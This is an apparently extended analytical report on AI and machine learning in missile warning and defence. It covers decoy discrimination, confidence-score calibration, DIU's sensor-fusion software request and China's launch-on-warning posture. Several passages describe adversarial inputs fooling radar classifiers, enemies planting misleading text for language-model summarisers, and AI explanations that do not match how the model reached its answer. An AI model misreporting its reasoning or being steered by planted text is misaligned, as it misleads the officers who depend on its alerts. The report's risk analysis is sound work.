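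Distance weakens the radar echo from a warhead just as it does from a vehicle. The echo's strength falls with the fourth power of the range, so a radar that gets a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels from an object at 1,000 kilometres gets only 5 decibels from the same object at about 1,780 kilometres. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the noise level at which it was measured.

Classifiers are also difficult to compare. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) explains that research on the intentions of military aircraft has no common public dataset, so its results could not be compared directly with earlier ones. Warhead research has a similar problem because each team tends to simulate its own objects.

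### Objects missing from the training data

Some researchers build classifiers that can label an object "unknown". Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition Method for Radar Target HRRP*, combine this ability with learning from very few examples. Like the distance check for infrared launches, such methods reject an object that is too unlike every known type. *Unified Calibration-Based Failure Prediction Quantization for Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) instead scores how far each object's classification can be trusted. Its method outperformed other methods on two datasets, but neither paper is specific to missiles.

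An "unknown" label would do little against a well-made decoy, because its designers meant it to resemble a known warhead. The defence would also still have to decide whether to fire at an object labelled "unknown".

A high score on simulated objects shows that their radar echoes contain enough information to tell them apart, given the chosen shapes, movements and noise. This is a useful test because a method that fails in simulation is unlikely to work in flight. But the score does not measure how often the classifier would recognise an opponent's real decoys. Official simulations have the same weakness. The American Physical Society reports that the Missile Defense Agency developed its own threat models without validation by the Defense Intelligence Agency. In 2021 the Pentagon's test office judged that the Missile Defense Agency's modelling "lags behind operationally realistic threats"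 in countermeasures, debris and other respects.

### Ten warheads among 100 objects

Suppose a radar tracks 100 objects, 10 of them warheads, and a classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of the warheads and 95 per cent of the other objects. On average, it will flag 9.5 warheads and 4.5 harmless objects, so about a third of the objects it flags will be harmless despite its 95 per cent accuracy.

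The United States has 44 interceptors in its Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, which is meant to protect the country from ICBMs. The American Physical Society says the defence would fire four or five at each object it could not rule out. At four per object, it would need 400 interceptors for all 100 objects, or 56 for the 14 the classifier flagged. The 44 it has would run out after 11 objects. If it chose those 11 at random from the 14, it would leave about two flagged warheads untargeted.

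Firing several interceptors does not help against a warhead that the classifier has called harmless. If its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of the 10 warheads is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent.

A lower threshold would reduce that chance but use up the interceptors sooner.

An estimate of attack size is easier in one respect, because it needs only the number of warheads and not the identity of each. Reporting all 14 flagged objects as warheads would overstate the attack by 40 per cent. But if analysts know the error rates, they can correct for them. With F flagged objects out of N, the estimated number of warheads is

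W = (F − 0.05 × N) / 0.9.

For 14 flagged objects out of 100, this gives 10. Chance alone would typically put the estimate off by two or three.

The correction fails if the attacker has changed the error rates. In the table, analysts continue to use the formula above.

| Situation | Objects flagged | Warheads among them | Interceptors needed, at four each | Estimated warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
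| Error rates match the tests | 14 | 9.5 | 56 | 10 |
| Better decoys: 20% of harmless objects pass as warheads | 27.5 | 9.5 | 110 | 25 |
| Disguised warheads: the classifier finds only half | 9.5 | 5 | 38 | 5 |

Better decoys use up the interceptors and make the attack look two and a half times its real size. Disguised warheads may be worse for the defence, because it appears to have enough interceptors but fires none at half of the warheads.

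Infrared satellites count the missiles during boost, and intelligence may establish how many warheads each type can carry, so attack assessment does not rely on radar alone for the number of warheads. If the satellites detected 10 missiles that can each carry only one warhead, an estimate of 25 warheads must be wrong. The radar count is more useful when each missile might carry several warheads, but radar detects the missiles too late for the first judgement, so a program that counted warheads could only refine an assessment.

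### The case for a better radar

A more capable radar can help any classifier by giving it stronger echoes and longer observations. The main American example is the Long Range Discrimination Radar at Clear, Alaska, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Long Range Discrimination Radar* describes as a system for distinguishing ICBMs from decoys. It uses S-band waves, about 10 centimetres long. The US Sea-Based X-band Radar, which floats, uses shorter waves that provide finer detail, but it has a very narrow field of view and crews have to move it into position before an attack. The American Physical Society accepts that the Alaska radar should be able to observe several missiles for long periods, though with less detail.

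The radar first tracked an ICBM test target years later than planned. Breaking Defense's *Missile Defense Agency's long-range radar tracks ICBM test target for first time* (2025) reports that the agency had planned the test for fiscal 2022 and then for 2023. According to Janes, an aircraft released the target over the northern Pacific, and it flew more than 2,000 kilometres. The radar's data supported a simulated interception. The agency said early indications were that the radar had met the mission's requirements.

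Space Daily, whose account seems to follow that of the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, adds that the target carried countermeasures. There appears to be no public figure for how well the radar separated the warhead from other objects. A radar must track every object to pick out the warhead, but tracking them does not identify which one it is.

The U.S. Space Force accepted the Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) for operations on 4 December 2025. Its announcement, *CFC LRDR operational acceptance* (2025), says the radar has "proven ballistic missile defense algorithms". There appears to be no public information on whether any of these algorithms use machine learning.

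The Missile Defense Agency also wants a new radar for Golden Dome, President Trump's planned nationwide missile defence. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *MDA approaches industry for Golden Dome missile-defense radar*, a demonstration must include at least 24 incoming missiles, each with one or more re-entry vehicles plus spent boosters, decoys, jammers and debris. That would be much harder than a test with a single target, although its value would depend on who designed the decoys.

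### The physicists' objection

The American Physical Society argues that missile defence differs from ordinary engineering because an intelligent opponent can change the problem. After reviewing decades of work, its panel concluded that discrimination would "remain unsolved" even if engineers fixed the interceptors' other faults. The panel expected American defences to have little capability for the next 15 years, even against North Korea.

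The test record supports the panel's concern. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group critical of the programme, describes two early flights, in 1997 and 1998, in which an interceptor's kill vehicle only observed a group of objects, and its sensor could not distinguish some of them from the mock warhead. Later tests used decoys that looked different from the warhead. According to the American Physical Society, these decoys were much brighter or dimmer than the target, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use the difference. These tests involved the kill vehicle's own infrared sensor, so they are only indirect evidence about the Alaska radar.

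The best official answer is a 2024 assessment by the Pentagon's test director, quoted in the physicists' report. The director concluded that the full system had demonstrated it could defend against a small number of missiles with "simple countermeasures". The physicists agree that it may have some capability against such an attack, so much of the disagreement is about how soon North Korea could build better countermeasures.

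Neither side can settle that from public evidence. The physicists cite a 1999 US intelligence assessment that countries developing missiles would probably have countermeasures by the time they tested an ICBM. They point out that North Korea has shown it can break up a rocket stage, which could create debris with echoes similar to a warhead's. But they acknowledge that nobody has published details of North Korea's decoys. They also write that lookalike decoys might need flight tests, which could give American sensors a chance to observe them. If an attacker instead hid the warhead inside a balloon, it might be able to test the balloon on the ground, out of sight.

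The Missile Defense Agency does not appear to have published a direct reply to the 2025 report. Supporters of missile defence often make a broader case. *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that defences deter attacks and give leaders more time and options. Even an imperfect defence may do this, but that does not answer the objection about decoys.

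The physicists have the stronger argument about classifiers. A better radar makes an attacker's task harder because a decoy must match the warhead in more ways. But a classifier can use those extra measurements only if its training data include decoys like the attacker's, or if the decoys differ from warheads in a way the attacker cannot hide.

### Deception and interference

Small, deliberate changes to an input, called adversarial changes, can sometimes cause a deep network to give the wrong answer. *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification* (2024) tests this for radar and examines whether changes made to mislead one network also mislead others. That matters because an opponent would probably not have a copy of the defender's classifier. Such results do not establish that an attack would work, because changing a recorded signal in a laboratory is much easier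 than building an object that produces the changed echo in space.

An opponent could also use jammers to create false echoes. *Motion Characteristics-Based Target Maneuver Detection* (2025) describes a statistical test that identifies such false targets in midcourse flight by their movement. The test worked in simulation, and because it does not use a learned classifier, it could provide a separate check on one.

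Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could disrupt radar measurements. The American Physical Society cites Defense Department research from 1963 on how electrically charged regions of the upper atmosphere affect UHF radar, the type the United States uses for missile warning. Even regions much smaller and thinner than those a nuclear explosion would create caused average tracking errors of 4 kilometres and made the apparent strength of echoes vary by a factor of 10,000. A classifier that relied on echo strength would be unreliable under these conditions, and the warning radars would have trouble tracking the objects at all.

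Independent testing could reveal some of these failures in advance. In 2010 JASON, a group of scientific advisers, recommended that outside laboratories play the opponent and set "Red Team challenges" for the missile defence system. To test a classifier, one team could design decoys and disguised warheads, and the developers would run the classifier on their radar echoes without having trained it on any of them.

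## The Pentagon's 2026 request for AI that fuses sensor data into threat alerts

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, requested AI software that would fuse data on space and missile threats in its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. Fusion means combining reports from several sensors and other sources into one picture of an event. DIU accepted proposals until 24 September 2026.

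DIU is asking for a prototype. The software is not part of ITW/AA, and DIU's project description mentions neither ITW/AA nor NORAD. As of October 2026, there appears to be no public announcement that DIU has chosen a company.

### Inputs, speed and workflows

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) wants the software to combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, maps and classified intelligence reports. It would produce displays for operators and send data directly to other programs, including automated command-and-control systems. DIU writes that existing tools struggle to separate closely spaced objects and to keep models of enemy weapons current.

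Results must appear within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably within two. The limit covers only processing, so meeting it would not help a radar detect a missile sooner. In strategic warning, the longest delays come from the radar horizon and from calls between command posts. A few seconds matter much more when troops are under attack from short-range missiles, or when an interceptor is chasing an object that travels 35 kilometres in five seconds.

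DIU expects the software to receive 20 to 30 megabytes of data a minute in normal use, with bursts of up to 5 gigabytes. An infrared sensor that records a million-pixel image every second, at two bytes a pixel, produces 120 megabytes a minute. The normal rate is therefore too low for the raw images from even one such sensor. The software would probably work mostly with reports that other programs had already processed, and it could not recover a faint missile signal that those programs had discarded.

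DIU asks for open standards, which let programs exchange data without making their code public. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) instead describes the planned system as open-source.

Each alert would carry a confidence score and could feed three types of workflow. DIU does not define these types, but its terms for them have usual meanings.

| Workflow | What follows an alert | What happens if the alert is false |
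|---|---|---|
| Analyst-in-the-loop | Nothing, until a person approves it | The person can reject it before it has any effect |
| Human-on-the-loop | The next step, unless a person stops it | The person has to notice the mistake in time |
| Automated | The next step, without a person | The error passes straight to the next system |

Human-on-the-loop control resembles the automatic mode in which Patriot shot down the F/A-18. DIU does not specify which tasks it would automate. Automatically asking another satellite to look at a bright spot carries little risk, but automatically sending an attack warning to a command post could be very risky.

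If a prototype succeeds, the department could award a much larger production contract without another competition, and any organisation in the department could use that contract. Companies must first demonstrate their software in an unclassified setting, where it cannot be tested on secret missile signatures.

The software could also influence nuclear warning from outside ITW/AA. General John Hyten, then the second-highest US military officer, said in 2020 that NC3 would operate in "significant elements" of the Pentagon's planned network for conventional forces. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Hruby and Miller (2021) quote Hyten and warn that a mistaken analysis could pass from conventional tools into NC3 through such connections.

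### Matching tracks across sensors

Fusion software first converts all reports to the same time standard and map coordinates. For a missile travelling at 7 kilometres a second, a clock error of half a second shifts its calculated position by 3.5 kilometres. The software then has to match reports that describe the same object.

By the time a radar detects an ICBM, the infrared satellite has usually lost it. The software therefore projects the infrared track forward and compares the predicted position with the radar's measurement. In the example below, two missiles fly close together, and the table gives the distance in kilometres between each predicted position and each radar track.

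| | Radar track 1 | Radar track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared prediction A | 30 | 75 |
| Infrared prediction B | 10 | 35 |

If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 30 kilometres, every pairing is plausible. A simple program would match the closest pair, B and 1, which leaves A with 2. A better program compares complete sets of matches by adding the squares of the distances. Matching B with 1 and A with 2 gives 10² + 75² = 5,725, while matching A with 1 and B with 2 gives 30² + 35² = 2,125. If the errors are normally distributed, the second set is about e^((5,725 − 2,125)/(2 × 30²)), or seven times, as likely as the first.

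Even at odds of seven to one, the less likely set of matches could be correct, so the software can keep both sets until more data arrive. A raid of 200 missiles would allow more than 10^370 possible sets, but standard algorithms can find the best one without listing them all. A machine-learning program could improve the matching by using missile type as well as position.

Once it has matched two tracks, the software combines their estimates and gives more weight to the more precise one. If the infrared data predict an impact point to within 30 kilometres and the radar to within 10, the radar gets nine times the weight, and the combined uncertainty is

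1 / √(1/30² + 1/10²) ≈ 9.5 kilometres.

The formula assumes that the two errors are independent. If both predictions rely on the same wrong model of the missile, combining them makes the answer look more precise without making it more accurate.

### Test, accident, limited strike or mass raid

Once the tracks are combined, the software can compare possible explanations of the event. Sensor data are good for telling some of these explanations apart but no help with others.

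| Explanation | What sensors would normally detect | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No missile | A report that other sensors with a clear view do not share | Maintenance and exercise records |
| Test or space launch | One or a few rockets on course for a test range or orbit | Launch notices |
| Accidental or unauthorised launch | One or a few missiles that may be heading for a real target | Messages from the other government and intelligence about its orders |
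| Limited strike | The same as for an accident | The same as for an accident |
| Mass raid | Many missiles from several areas within minutes | Little, once independent sensors agree |

The table below covers a case in which infrared and radar have both confirmed one missile on course for an American city. It starts with invented odds for any launch and updates them with Bayes' rule. In the crisis column, officers initially put the chance of a limited strike at 1 per cent, ten times the peacetime figure.

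| Explanation | Peacetime chance before the evidence | Chance of this evidence if the explanation is true | Peacetime chance afterwards | Crisis chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 98.8% | 0.01% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Accident | 1% | 50% | 89.3% | 49.5% |
| Limited strike | 0.1% | 50% | 8.9% | 49.5% |
| Mass raid | 0.1% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The evidence makes a test or a mass raid very unlikely. But it fits an accident and a limited strike equally well, so the odds of an accident versus a limited strike stay where the officers set them, at ten to one in peacetime and one to one in a crisis. A second launch would change those odds, and the software would also have to recalculate the probability of a mass raid.

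As with missile types, the program needs a "none of these" category for causes such as simulated data on a live line. Its designers have to decide how much evidence should count towards that category.

Agahi argues that AI may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat. DIU's software would receive some of that context through intelligence reports. But there are no past missile attacks of this kind to learn from, so someone has to choose how much a given report should raise the estimated odds that a launch is a threat.

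Adding context can also lead to double counting. If the software has already raised its score because of a crisis, an officer who knows about the crisis may raise the estimate again. A display that separates the starting assumption from the effect of the sensor data would make this mistake easier to avoid.

Hruby and Miller suggest that a well-trained AI system could be better than people at telling a nuclear warhead from a conventional one. The sensors can't detect what a warhead contains, so software would have to infer it from the type of missile or its base. That inference is unreliable for missiles that can carry either kind of warhead.

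### What a score of 95 per cent means

As with the radar classifier, a confidence score depends on how common threats were in the training data. Developers often use equal numbers of threats and harmless events, because a model trained on few threats may miss them. When a well-calibrated model trained this way gives a score of 95 per cent, it is right 19 times in 20, as long as half of the events it assesses are threats.

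In service, perhaps only one event in 1,000 is a threat. Out of a million events, 1,000 would then be threats and 999,000 harmless. If 1.9 per cent of the threats score 95 per cent, so do 0.1 per cent of the harmless events, because the training data fixed that ratio at 19 to 1. This gives 19 threats and 999 harmless events with the same score, and the chance that any one of them is a threat is

19 / (19 + 999) ≈ 1.9 per cent.

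Higher scores lose less of their meaning, but they still lose a lot.

| Score from balanced training data | Chance of a threat when one event in 1,000 is a threat |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 50% |
| 99.99% | 91% |

An operator might treat 99 and 99.99 per cent as equally certain, even though the event is probably harmless at 99 per cent and probably a threat at 99.99. A display that rounds to whole numbers would show the higher figure as 100.

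Developers can correct the score if they know the real share of threats, r. For a model trained on equal numbers, a score s becomes

corrected odds = s/(1 − s) × r/(1 − r).

They can estimate r for a question such as whether a track is a missile, because crews eventually learn the answer for many tracks. Nobody has a reliable value of r for whether a launch is a nuclear attack, so nobody can check whether a score for that answer is calibrated.

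Very high confidence scores are hard to verify even on ordinary events. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a score of 99.99 per cent is wrong no more than once in 10,000 cases, developers would need about 30,000 cases with that score and no errors. DIU requires confidence scores and documentation of the training data, but its project description sets no standard for calibration. The documentation would at least let officials see how common threats were in that data.

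### One model fed by both sensors

Dual phenomenology is persuasive because something that causes a false detection by an infrared satellite should not also cause one by a radar. But if one model processes both feeds, an error in the infrared data can affect how it interprets the radar data.

In July 2021, General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, explained that an alert from one sensor could prompt a closer look with another, Defense Daily reported. Pointing a radar at the right place gives it a better chance of detecting a real missile, but it is dangerous if the software also lowers the radar's detection threshold because of the first alert.

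The radar in the earlier example confirmed 99 per cent of real attacks and 0.1 per cent of false alarms, so its confirmation multiplied the odds of an attack by 990. If a lower threshold raises those rates to 99.9 and 2 per cent, confirmation multiplies the odds by only about 50, although the display would still show that infrared and radar agree.

A neural network can learn to do the same without being programmed to. If nearly every launch detected in infrared in its training data also had a radar track, it may treat a faint radar echo as a missile whenever the infrared signal is strong, so the radar confirmation partly repeats the infrared report.

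A bug or a hostile input could also affect both feeds at once. That would be a common-mode failure like NORAD's in 1979, and the model would report a single error as two confirmations.

Several design choices would preserve more of the independence.

| Design | Error it helps to contain | Weakness that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Separate infrared and radar programs, from different developers | A bug or training gap in one program | Both may rely on the same intelligence about enemy missiles |
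| Each program records its answer before receiving the other's | One answer influencing the other | Takes slightly longer |
| Officers see both separate answers beside the fused picture | A fused picture that hides a disagreement | Busy officers may look only at the fused picture |
| Other command posts receive sensor data directly | A fault in NORAD's fusion software | Does not correct errors in the sensors themselves |

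Engineers can test whether the program assesses infrared and radar evidence independently by inserting a fake missile into the infrared feed alone. If the program's confidence in the radar evidence rises, the two assessments are not independent. The Defense Innovation Unit's requirement for data provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from, would also help officers notice when two reports came from the same sensor.

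A joint model could detect a missile that two separate programs would both miss, by combining signals that are each too faint to trigger an alert. That extra sensitivity may be worth having for regional warning, where missed missiles are the greater worry. For strategic warning of ICBMs, whose plumes are very bright, keeping the programs independent is probably more important.

Hruby and Miller describe two other changes that would affect dual phenomenology. Future warning of hypersonic missiles might pair two types of space sensor and leave out ground radar. An infrared camera and a radar, both in orbit, would provide dual phenomenology, but two infrared cameras would not.

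Hruby and Miller also suggest that an alert could go out before radar confirmation if a satellite detects a launch from a site where analysts have already noticed preparations. That would give leaders more time, and the preparations would make it less likely that the detection was a sensor error. But crews also prepare for tests, so the preparations would be much weaker evidence that the launch was an attack. Hruby and Miller expect leaders to adjust their options if radar does not confirm the alert. That may take a while, since bomber crews stayed on alert during the June 1980 false alarms well after NORAD had rejected the data.

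### Detecting faulty sensors

Software can also monitor the sensors. Warning radars regularly track satellites whose orbits are well known, so a program can compare each measurement with the correct position. If a radar's distance errors normally average zero with a standard deviation of 50 metres, a 40-metre error on one satellite is within normal variation, but an average error of 40 metres over 25 satellites is four times what chance would typically produce (50/√25 = 10 metres) and suggests a fault.

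Machine learning could extend this to combinations of readings, such as temperature, power and noise, that precede a failure. Hruby and Miller think AI might identify a faulty warning system and suggest a repair. They note that there are few records of warning failures to learn from, so developers would have to simulate many.

Most of the false alarms described so far did not begin with a faulty sensor, so monitoring the sensors would have caught few of them. To catch the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, a monitor would also have had to cover the computers and communication lines, where it could have compared the missile counts on the displays with the sensors' reports.

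An attack can also look like a fault. A radar that suddenly stops reporting may have lost power, or a submarine-launched missile may have destroyed it. A program that treated every silent sensor as faulty would discard some of the earliest evidence of an attack. A safer monitor would report a sensor's condition separately and leave its data on the screen.

### Language models as summarisers

Officers cannot read a large file of intelligence reports in the first minutes of a warning. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce writing, could summarise the reports for them. DIU's project description includes written reports among the inputs and invites "semantic technologies", meaning software that works with the meaning of data, but it does not mention language models by name.

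Finding documents would be a good use of AI. Norway's 1995 launch notice did not reach the radar crew. A program that searched incoming messages for mentions of rocket launches planned from Andøya that month might have shown them the notice.

Summaries are riskier because they leave things out. A model could turn "possible" into "probable", invent a detail, or write that two sources agree when both copied the same report. An enemy could also plant misleading text for the model to find. The European Leadership Network's *AI and nuclear command control and communications* (2024) reports significant concerns about whether large models are reliable or suitable enough for functions that affect nuclear weapons decisions.

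Designers could reduce these risks by linking every sentence in a summary to the original report and having ordinary software copy the numbers, but officers would still need time to check the result. At 240 words a minute, an officer needs 25 seconds to read a 100-word summary, which is five times DIU's limit for producing a result. Opening the sources adds more time.

There is little public evidence that language models are already used in missile warning. Saltini and colleagues consider it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is being integrated into NC3, and cite work by OpenAI and Anthropic with the US Energy Department's nuclear laboratories. Those projects involve research and model evaluation. The laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not run the warning system, so the projects are weak evidence about what NORAD uses.

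### The case for fusion

Military commanders' main argument for AI is that they collect far more data than people can use. Saltini and colleagues report that General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, called AI "central" to modernising NC3 in his 2025 statement to Congress. He wanted to use it to process data, share information with allies and support decisions, with people keeping the final say over nuclear use.

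NORAD has some practical experience from Pathfinder, an earlier project with DIU that fuses data from more than 300 sensors. VanHerck said that NORAD had previously left about 98 per cent of the data from its northern air defence radars unanalysed, and that Pathfinder could assess all of it. In Air Force Times' *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats it used to miss* (2021), he described a test on data from 2015, when a man landed a gyrocopter near the US Capitol. No single system had recognised the aircraft at the time, but Pathfinder found it in the combined data. (VanHerck placed the landing on the White House lawn.)

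Mike Brown, DIU's director at the time, told the same outlet that NORAD's staff had about 12 minutes to decide whether an attack was coming and that Pathfinder had "cut minutes off that". According to FedScoop's *Combatant commander tasked with homeland defense warns of shortage of AI capabilities*, VanHerck said he still lacked the AI to give American and Canadian leaders enough time to decide. He also pointed to exercises in which AI detected changes in an adversary's forces, and said such detection could provide days of notice.

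These results come from air defence, where Pathfinder is used to detect aircraft, drones and cruise missiles. These can be slow, small and hard to separate from birds or weather, whereas a large ballistic missile is bright and follows a predictable path after burnout. The unused 98 per cent may have been mostly clutter. In the gyrocopter test, the analysts knew there was an aircraft to find, and the published account does not give the number of false targets Pathfinder produced. No one has published measurements to support Brown's estimate of the minutes saved.

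Hruby and Miller estimate that an ICBM attack would leave about 15 minutes for a decision, and they argue that faster fusion of sensor data could extend that time. AI could compare a plume with earlier launches from the same place, and additional sources could support or refute a warning. They conclude that AI used with today's sensors would probably make nuclear war less likely if governments managed the risks. They are less confident about AI combined with large new sensor networks, because a country that feared losing its mobile missiles might fire them early.

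War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) also argues that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning, if its designers account for the strengths and limits of both people and machines.

### The critics' case

The same study by Hruby and Miller contains much of the argument against using AI for this work. Training data are sparse, and people may not notice an error or have time to work out their own answer. Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that neither sufficiently transparent AI systems nor adequate methods of testing them existed yet. DIU now requires transparent reasoning, but that does not show that any company can provide it. A program can also produce a plausible explanation that does not match how it reached its answer.

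CNA, a US research organisation that studies defence, adds that AI programs may interact unpredictably within a larger system. Fusion makes this more likely. If one program filters infrared tracks and another has learned to combine them, updating the filter changes the second program's inputs and may shift its scores, even though nobody has altered the second program. Developers would have to retest the whole chain after each update, making it harder to achieve DIU's goal of letting companies upgrade components independently.

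CNA also warns that operators may lose skills they no longer practise, and that AI could leave less time for decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that some of the risks are inherent in machine learning, so they would remain even in a well-run programme.

Supporters and critics disagree most sharply about how the time saved in processing will be used. Supporters assume that leaders will get those minutes to think or wait for more evidence, while critics fear that commanders will expect faster decisions. The outcome depends on the rules for using the time, not on the software. If fusion produced a clear picture two minutes earlier and the rules then brought the president into the call two minutes earlier, he would have more time to deliberate but no more radar evidence when he first heard the warning. If the rules instead reserved those minutes for checking,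 officers would have a better chance of catching a mistake.

The case for fusion is strongest for matching tracks, finding launch notices and using neglected data, where crews can check the software against known answers. It is much weaker for a score meant to measure the chance of a nuclear attack.

### Golden Dome and automatic interception

Golden Dome, the planned nationwide missile defence, could connect warning data to weapons that fire within seconds. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in its command-and-control system. MeriTalk describes a separate DIU request for inexpensive space sensors that can supply the accurate, real-time data needed to intercept a missile. DIU's description of its fusion software does not mention Golden Dome, but software that sends alerts directly to automated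 systems could serve such a defence.

The pressure to automate is greatest for interceptors meant to hit a missile while its engines are burning. If an ICBM burns for four minutes, a satellite detects it after one, and an interceptor needs two to reach it, one minute remains to confirm the launch, choose a target and fire. Interceptors that hit warheads later in flight allow more time for a person to approve the shot.

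It also makes sense to set a lower threshold for firing an interceptor than for warning the president. Firing at a false track may waste only the interceptor, while failing to fire could let a missile destroy a city. But a mistaken launch could still be serious if the target were a crewed space rocket, or if another country took the interceptor for an attacking missile.

If both systems use the same fused alert, the lower standard could affect nuclear warning. Officers might take the firing of an interceptor as confirmation of an attack, even though it was fired in response to data already on their screens. To prevent this, the warning display would have to label the firing as a response to the original alert and give it no weight as evidence.

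## China's early warning system and its fear of faster American decisions

For decades China had little use for early warning because it stored its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to retaliate only after an attack had landed, according to *Launch on warning*, an article on the Polish defence news site Defence24. The Pentagon now believes China is trying to gain the ability to fire while incoming missiles are still in flight. Chinese military researchers fear that AI will help the United States find and destroy China's missiles before China can use them.

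### Satellites, radars and a long wait for confirmation

The main public source on the system is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), an annual report to Congress. It calls the Chinese plan "early warning counterstrike" and describes it as similar to launch on warning. It says that China's infrared satellites, known as Huoyan-1, can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. The Pentagon gives no source for either figure. The 90-second figure is believable because the older American DSP satellites detect most slow-moving ICBMs after about a minute.

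The number of satellites is less certain. Defence24 puts it at three to five, stationed over the Indian Ocean, the South China Sea and the Pacific. According to Defence24, the Pentagon counted at least one in 2019 and at least three in 2022. The 2025 report adds two launches in 2024 and early 2025, which would make at least five if all of them still work.

Only the satellites over the Pacific can see a launch from the American interior. A geostationary satellite can see about 81 degrees of longitude to either side along the equator, and the American missile fields are well over 100 degrees of longitude from the South China Sea. If China has just one satellite over the Pacific, it has no stereo coverage of those fields, and would have no satellite coverage of them if that one failed. Defence24 reports that Chinese analysts want more sensors to confirm an attack.

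China also has large ground radars, which the Pentagon thinks can "probably" confirm a satellite alert. Defence24 cites a 2025 study by two American scholars, David Logan and Phillip Saunders, who counted at least seven radars at six sites. Chinese reports put their range at about 4,000 kilometres. At that distance, the Earth's curve hides everything below about 1,150 kilometres, not far below the highest point of an ICBM's flight.

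An American ICBM flying 10,000 kilometres on the lowest-energy path to a target near one of these radars would take about 32 minutes to arrive, and would come within the radar's range and view about 21 minutes after launch. Chinese leaders would therefore have only infrared evidence for some 17 minutes after the first alert. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, compares the Chinese arrangement to American and Russian dual phenomenology. The principle is the same, but American radars in Greenland and the United Kingdom can confirm an attack from Russia much earlier in the missile's flight.

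### Loaded silos and stored warheads

Early warning counterstrike also requires missiles that can launch within minutes. China has built about 320 silos for solid-fuelled ICBMs in three desert fields, and the U.S. Department of Defense thinks China has "likely" loaded more than 100 of them. In December 2024, Chinese crews fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre, as they would have to in a counterstrike. Korda writes that his team has not been able to confirm the number of loaded silos from commercial satellite images, though the Pentagon may have secret intelligence.

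The missile in a loaded silo may not have a warhead. Kristensen (2026), who tracks nuclear arsenals for the same federation, thinks China keeps most of its warheads in storage. He estimates, with "considerable uncertainty", that about 34 warheads might have been on missiles in January 2026, some of them on submarines. If he is right, at least two-thirds of the missiles in 100 loaded silos had no warhead and could not have been used in a nuclear counterstrike.

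A Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Chinese military textbooks and internal publications suggest nuclear brigades are moving to higher alert and might be shifting towards launch on warning. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) cautions against the worst-case assumptions of some American officials, such as that China has abandoned its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Those assumptions could be correct, but according to the study they are not necessarily the most likely outcome. There is good public evidence that China is building and practising a launch-on-warning option, but much weaker evidence that it has adopted launch on warning as a standing policy.

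China repeated its no-first-use pledge in November 2025 (Zhang 2026, *China's Nuclear Buildup*). An early warning counterstrike is consistent with that pledge only if the warning is correct. If China launched one in response to a false warning, it would have used nuclear weapons first by mistake.

### The 90-second estimate

On 23 November 2026 the New York Times published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies by civilian and military researchers. According to the review, as quoted in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026), two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision process from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

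That is their estimate of what AI and other technologies could make possible. The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News), in *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, and the French technology site Clubic, in *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*, both describe it as a hypothetical scenario. Neither gives the study's title or the calculation behind the figure. The figure is unrelated to the 90 seconds in which Chinese satellites reportedly detect a launch, although the numbers match.

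Faster computers could not achieve such a cut on their own. In Blair's reconstruction, an American president gives an order about 17 minutes after a Russian launch, and most of that time goes to assessment, calls, a briefing and deliberation. A person speaking at 150 words a minute could say 225 words in 90 seconds, with no time left for a question. The United States would have to drop most of those human steps or make the decision before the emergency began. The fusion software that the Defense Innovation Unit wants would save only processing time.

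Publicly available writings are limited evidence of what a government intends. Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist who studies the Chinese military, explains in ChinaTalk's *Under the Nuclear Shadow* that they can show what the military researches and teaches, but not its war plans or what leaders were thinking. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) notes that the Times review includes no official Chinese statement. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University rather than an official, told the newspaper that these risks weigh heavily in China's strategic thinking.

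### Does a faster American decision leave China less time?

According to *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети* on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, the researchers argue that AI could speed up American decisions in a crisis and so leave rivals less time to react. Whether it would depends on the point from which that time is measured.

Once American missiles are in the air, the time China's leaders have to decide is

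decision time = flight time − time to alert − time to launch.

If an American missile takes 32 minutes to arrive, China receives an alert after four minutes, and launching its own missiles takes an assumed five minutes, Chinese leaders would have 23 minutes to decide. A faster American decision to launch would not reduce that time, because it would not shorten the missile's flight.

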